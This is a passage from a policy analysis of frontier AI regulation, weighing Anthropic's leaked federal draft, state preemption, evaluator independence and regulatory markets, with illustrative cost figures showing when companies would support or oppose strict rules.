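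Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of causing $50 billion in damage, and blocking it for a month would cost the developer and its customers $300 million. The expected damage is $1 billion, so a comparison of the two favors blocking the model. Under the draft, the department would first have to persuade the judge that a 2 percent chance made the disaster foreseeable and imminent. FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the model without first persuading a judge, even if the developer used it only internally.

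Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses it. Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz answered that those dangers are ordinary in scale, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He pointed out that even for workplaces, a judge can order a temporary halt without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down at once and argue in court afterwards.

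Anthropic had reason to fear abuse. By Mowshowitz's account, the government had already acted on the company's Fable 5 model first and argued its case later, in "a terrible ad hoc fashion." Hashim also thinks the company wrote the draft after a capricious administration had targeted it. But a quick court hearing after the block would also protect a developer from an arbitrary official, and it would leave the public less exposed in the meantime than the safeguard Anthropic chose, which was better for the company.

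### Standards that nobody can update

The draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to decide what counts as a safe model. Hashim found this indefensible because Anthropic's own co-founder, Jack Clark, had recently said that AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year. A statute written for 2026 models could be out of date before any company complied with it.

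Fear of political interference might also explain this clause, since an official who can set standards can use them to punish a particular company. If that were the reason, it would have made sense to leave the states free to respond to new dangers, but the draft restricted them too.

### Preemption

Anthropic's draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those three areas cover most of what California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers. States would have kept their laws on child safety, civil rights and whistleblowers, and people could still have sued under state common law. Hashim considers this part of the draft broadly similar to FRONTIER. He lists the three existing state laws among those FRONTIER would override, while BillTrack50 describes a ban on new state duties.

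FRONTIER's sponsors defend preemption as a way to set one clear standard. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, prefers uniform rules to fifty different sets, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Developers would save money by filing one report instead of three. In its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group ARI objects to losing state safeguards and says the bill gives whistleblowers nowhere to report violations.

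Anthropic's draft went further than FRONTIER by stopping state legislatures, courts, and federal officials outside the Commerce Department from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder to get under the bill than under existing law. Cimino said the government would keep its national security powers and export controls, but export controls do little about a model that an American company runs for American customers.

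Cimino said Anthropic would revise the draft's preemption language, which he called "not precise enough," to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the company had maintained since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. A practical reason to consider preemption at all, he said, was that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing an AI law that doesn't limit either state or federal regulation. Mowshowitz accepted that this reply was better than a defence of the original text, but still didn't think the draft offered the strong standard that Anthropic had made its condition.

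### What Anthropic was willing to support

Some of the draft's rules would cost Anthropic money. These rules cover company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research, and Hashim thinks they improve on FRONTIER. A company that wanted only the appearance of regulation could have left them out.

The draft also never became law, so by Wei and colleagues' definition Anthropic captured nothing. The draft is better evidence of what the company would have accepted. Mowshowitz points out that people who circulate a bill are usually asking for what is in it, and this one would have created a federal law that was difficult to enforce or strengthen. The law might well have lasted, because the states could not have added to it, the department could not have tightened it, and the developers would have had little reason to seek its repeal. Support from a large company could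 therefore have made a rule last longer while also making it much weaker.

Safety advocates, who were supposed to be Anthropic's allies, prevented at least part of this. In Yandle's theory, the Baptists help their cause by watching whether the authorities enforce the law. Here the advocates read the draft before anyone had introduced it, and within four days of the leak Anthropic promised changes. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for wider federal powers and more freedom for the states. The criticism may have changed the company's position, but so may the Democrats' victory in the midterms. The advocates were also lucky to see the draft, which Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices since at least September. They could read it only because somebody gave it to Politico.

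## When a rule can be both lasting and binding

A company has a financial reason to prefer a rule to no rule when:

M > F + L

Here M is what the company gains because the rule raises its rivals' costs. F is what it pays to comply, and L is what it loses when the rule delays its products or keeps some off the market. Anthropic's leaked draft would have kept L small, since it would rarely have allowed the government to block a model.

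The table applies the condition to one large developer, with invented figures.

| Rule | M | F | L | Net effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | 0 | +$0.9 billion |
| Yearly audit and a six-month development pause | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $3 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Ban on its most advanced models | 0 | 0 | $20 billion | −$20 billion |

The company would lobby for the audit and against the pause. But if it expected the ban to pass unless the pause did, it would support the pause, because losing $2.1 billion is much better than losing $20 billion. It wouldn't need to be certain. If p is the chance that the ban follows when the pause fails, the company prefers the pause when:

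F + L − M < p × $20 billion

With these figures, that means any p above 10.5 percent.

The condition does not account for what executives believe about AI's dangers. A chief executive who thinks AI could kill millions of people may accept a loss to prevent it, for as long as the company's investors allow.

### Why moats favour mild rules

A company can take over a failed rival's customers only once. Suppose the audit drives out every rival that can't afford it, and their business is worth $1 billion to the company. A stricter rule adds nothing to that gain unless it also removes a stronger rival, but each extra month of delay adds to L. At $0.5 billion a month, the company would accept a pause of up to 1.8 months in exchange for that gain and oppose anything longer. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposed would cost less per month than a full pause, because the company could keep selling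 its new model.

Even M may usually be small. It is small under the three state laws because they contain exemptions. Ball observed in 2025 that technology companies had rarely lobbied for moats in recent decades and had more often found ways to profit from existing rules.

Fear of a harsher rule can lead a company to support a strict one, but only while the fear lasts. Suppose that after a serious accident the company sees a 30 percent chance of a ban. Its expected loss from the ban is $6 billion, so it backs the pause. After three years without another serious accident, it puts the chance at 5 percent and the expected loss at $1 billion, which is less than the pause costs, so it lobbies for repeal. The pause may have prevented accidents during those years, and so reduced the fear of a ban that led the company to support it.

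The audit becomes easier for a company to support over time, because F falls once the company has hired compliance staff and built its reporting systems. L doesn't fall in the same way, because a pause that applies to every new model costs the company again each time.

Legislators who want a binding rule to last therefore have three options: keep L within what the company gains, find supporters who don't bear L, or make the rule harder to weaken after it passes. Several proposals try at least one of these.

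### Duties for the largest companies only

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that frontier AI law should cover companies instead of models. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The duties could extend to anything risky that the company does, including how it guards its algorithms, screens its staff and uses models internally.

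Some proponents of regulating AI companies rather than individual models compare frontier AI with banking. Regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They can approve drugs one by one because a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Thresholds based on models also go out of date quickly. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's computing threshold.

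This design removes most of M, because small rivals pay nothing. That takes away a selfish reason for the largest developers to support the law, but also the main reason for start-ups and their investors to attack it. Some may even defend it, because a start-up below the threshold has no F or L and gains when the law slows its largest competitors. Mistral similarly accepted the EU AI Act once the strict part applied mainly to American companies. A start-up's support would probably weaken as its own spending approached $1 billion.

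A developer could try to escape the rule by splitting $1.5 billion of research among three subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the split would be obvious.

A spending threshold may miss dangerous models from companies behind the frontier. Ball estimated that an AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. If so, a dangerous capability that costs $1 billion to develop this year would cost $100 million next year, and a company could reach it without coming near the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good way to regulate those companies, though they think the largest would still need rules of their own. A spending threshold can make a strict law easier to keep, but it can't ensure that the law covers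 every dangerous model.

### Evaluators that the developer doesn't choose

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could take its business to another, and many securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for a similar danger in AI, where evaluators depend on revenue from the companies they test. It also shows that a company can raise its score by choosing which results count. Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before releasing Llama 4. In simulations, testing 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points.

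Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose that developers neither choose nor directly pay their evaluators. Each developer would pay a compulsory fee into a common fund. An administrator independent of the developers and the evaluators would assign a licensed evaluator to each job and pay it for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it found. A developer could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but it couldn't ask for a more lenient one. A developer also couldn't pass by withholding evidence, because the evaluator could report that there wasn't enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

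The fee would hardly matter to a large developer, but the higher chance of an unwelcome result would matter more. Suppose the developer in the table releases one model a year, and a failed evaluation costs it $2 billion in delay. If evaluators it chose itself failed 1 percent of its models, its expected loss would be $20 million a year. If assigned evaluators failed 10 percent, the expected loss would be $200 million. The developer would still come out $0.7 billion ahead under the audit law, so it could support the law even with assigned evaluators. But choosing its own evaluators would save it an expected $180 million a year, so it would probably lobby for that right.

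Kalkar and colleagues give several precedents, but these support parts of the plan better than the whole. Drug companies pay fees that fund reviews of their products, but government staff do the reviewing. American public companies pay for a board that oversees auditors, but they still hire their own auditors. The closest match is in Britain, where the financial regulator can appoint an expert to review a company at the company's expense. Credit rating reform shows how hard it can be to take the choice of reviewer away from companies. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain new securities, but the final law ordered a study instead, and issuers generally still choose who rates their securities.

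Evaluators would naturally defend the fund, since it would guarantee them work. Kalkar and three colleagues belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they too have a stake in it. Public support for independence seems broad. In a Quinnipiac University poll that the four cite, 86 percent of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers even if development slowed. But few voters are likely to follow a dispute over who administers a fund.

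The main objection is that there are too few good evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified people overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies, and that the two groups share social circles and ideas about risk. A common fund also wouldn't stop evaluators from hoping for jobs at the companies they test, which was Karpf's worry.

Existing practice is far from this design. In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which lets evaluators earn an official state designation but doesn't require developers to use a designated evaluator. That month Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as a partner for its embedded evaluations.

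### Standards that an agency can update

Kalkar and colleagues estimate that a leading laboratory releases a model about every two months on average. If an agency took three years to revise a test, each laboratory would release about 18 models in that time. A legislature could write the goal into the statute and let an agency change the tests, within limits.

Companies may dislike this power more than the first version of the standards. Suppose the audit law leaves the company $0.9 billion better off, but the agency could later add the six-month pause, which would leave it $2.1 billion worse off. The company breaks even if it sees a 30 percent chance of that:

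0.7 × $0.9 billion − 0.3 × $2.1 billion = 0

Above 30 percent, the company would oppose a law even if it likes the current text. Legislators could reduce this fear by letting the agency update tests and thresholds but requiring a new vote for any long pause. This would keep the company's support, but the agency would lose some of its power to act in an emergency.

Dickinson raises a different problem, which legal scholars call ossification. American rulemaking has accumulated so many procedures and legal risks that agencies often avoid it and issue informal guidance instead. An agency may therefore have the power to update a standard and never use it. A deadline for reviewing each standard would help, though officials can meet it without updating the standard.

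The agency also needs to know what to change. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government confidentially how they trained each model, what tests they ran and what dangers they knew of. They wouldn't have to pass any test to register. Business customers would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, so officials could stop most sales quickly by suspending a registration. The register would add little to F, and it would give officials knowledge that they now have to get from lobbyists. But the power to suspend a model could add a great deal to L, so a company might welcome registration but oppose that power.

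Safety advocates would defend an agency like this, as would legislators who don't want to vote on technical details every year. The main risk for them is that a later government uses the same power to loosen the standards. It could also underfund the agency. Ball notes that the office enforcing American export controls on AI chips lacked proper funding even though both parties supported its work. Compulsory industry fees would help fund the agency but wouldn't protect it from a hostile director.

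### A place for people outside the industry

Wei and colleagues recommend giving civil society groups better access to policymaking, more technical expertise, and funding that doesn't come from industry. A law could give these groups early access to proposed standards and require officials to answer their objections in writing. The groups could then catch a weak definition before it became law, without depending on a leak.

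Kalkar and colleagues also propose publishing a statement of each evaluation's scope, result and limits. They want evaluators to examine everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks. If an evaluator tested an AI tutor, for example, schools, teachers and parents could use the findings. Parents who rely on those findings have a reason to defend the law, and they lose nothing when it delays a model they don't trust. But a law covering everyday uses would also put duties on more businesses, as Colorado's repealed law did.

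Some outsiders have money at stake. Ball warns that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could press a central AI regulator for rules that protect their own work, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession. In terms of the condition, such a profession has a large M and no F or L, so it could defend a strict rule for decades. It would be a more dependable ally than any AI company, but mainly for rules that protect jobs, and a rule that made lawyers check AI-written contracts would do nothing about biological weapons.

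The main objection to relying on civil society groups is that they have their own funders and priorities and may not speak for the public. Public First Action, for example, relies partly on Anthropic's money. Requiring groups to disclose their donors would at least let officials take this into account, and public funding could pay for experts who don't depend on the companies.

### Private regulators that compete

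Hadfield's most ambitious proposal is "regulatory markets," an idea she developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) starts from two problems: governments can't turn broad legal duties into technical requirements fast enough, and leaving the job to industry lets private companies make decisions that belong to elected officials.

Under their scheme, the government decides what regulation must achieve. For example, it might require that an AI model not make building a biological weapon easier than existing tools do. It then licenses several private regulators, which work out the tests and procedures to meet that goal. Each developer must sign up with one, pay it and follow its requirements. The regulators compete on cost and on the quality of their methods, and the government can suspend or cancel the licence of any regulator that fails to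 meet the goal.

American stockbrokers already have a private regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine or expel its members. A federal agency must approve its rules. It has no competitors, so it is a precedent for private regulation under public supervision but not for a market in which private regulators compete. Ball's voluntary certification scheme would also have competing private bodies.

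The private regulators and their investors would defend the system because their business would depend on it. AI companies might join them if competition kept F low. However, a private regulator earns fees whether its requirements are lax or strict, so its lobbyists would have strong reason to protect the legal duty to hire a regulator but much less reason to keep that duty demanding.

Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, which it defines as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. This definition can apply to private regulators as well as government agencies. A private regulator could be captured by its largest client, or could enrich itself through a legal duty that no longer protects anyone.

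Hadfield accepts that capture could happen, but thinks it is probably no more likely than with public regulators and may be less likely. A private regulator that goes easy on its clients may win more of them, but it loses them all if the government cancels its licence. It can also pay for better experts than most agencies can, and it has a reason to report competitors that mislead the government.

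This answer works best where the government can measure results. Officials can compare the accident rates of self-driving cars every year, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a lax private regulator lets the yearly chance of a catastrophe rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. Ten years would still have about a 90 percent chance of passing without one (0.99 to the tenth power), and the regulator's record would then look as good as a careful regulator's. Officials would have to inspect its methods instead, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to spare them from needing.

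Frontier AI may also have too few customers for such a market. With five to ten American developers and four private regulators, each regulator would have one to three clients, and losing a client could ruin it. The government might hesitate to cancel a regulator's licence if that left three developers without a regulator. Regulatory markets look more promising for hiring software or self-driving cars, where there are more companies to regulate and failures are easier to count. For frontier models, Kalkar's assigned evaluators seem safer, although assigning them would remove some of the competition that Hadfield hopes will produce better tests.

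### When the leaders disagree or change places

A cap on capability at the leader's present level would let its closest follower catch up, so the two companies may take opposite sides on it. Suppose the leader pays $0.1 billion to comply, loses $3 billion from the delay to its next model and gains nothing. The follower also pays $0.1 billion but gains $1 billion by catching up. The cap leaves the leader $3.1 billion worse off and the follower $0.9 billion better off.

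If the leading company and the one behind it later trade places, their positions on the limit may also reverse. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 while xAI was still catching up with OpenAI, though he may have had a different motive. In theory, a binding limit could always have the support of one large company, as long as one is behind.

However, companies also think ahead. Suppose each of two developers expects to lead half the time. Each would lose an average of $1.1 billion under repeated caps of this kind, so both oppose the law. With these figures, a company would support the cap for financial reasons only if it expected to be behind more than about 78 percent of the time. A company that expects to stay behind that long may have little money for lobbying. Fast changes of leadership, which Amodei describes as normal among American developers, therefore make this kind of support less reliable.

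Disagreement among large developers can still protect a strict rule by keeping them from opposing it together. Legislators find it easier to dismiss a claim that a law would destroy American AI when a leading developer says it can comply. But a legislator who wants every large developer's support will tend to favor the version that burdens each of them least, which will usually be a disclosure law.
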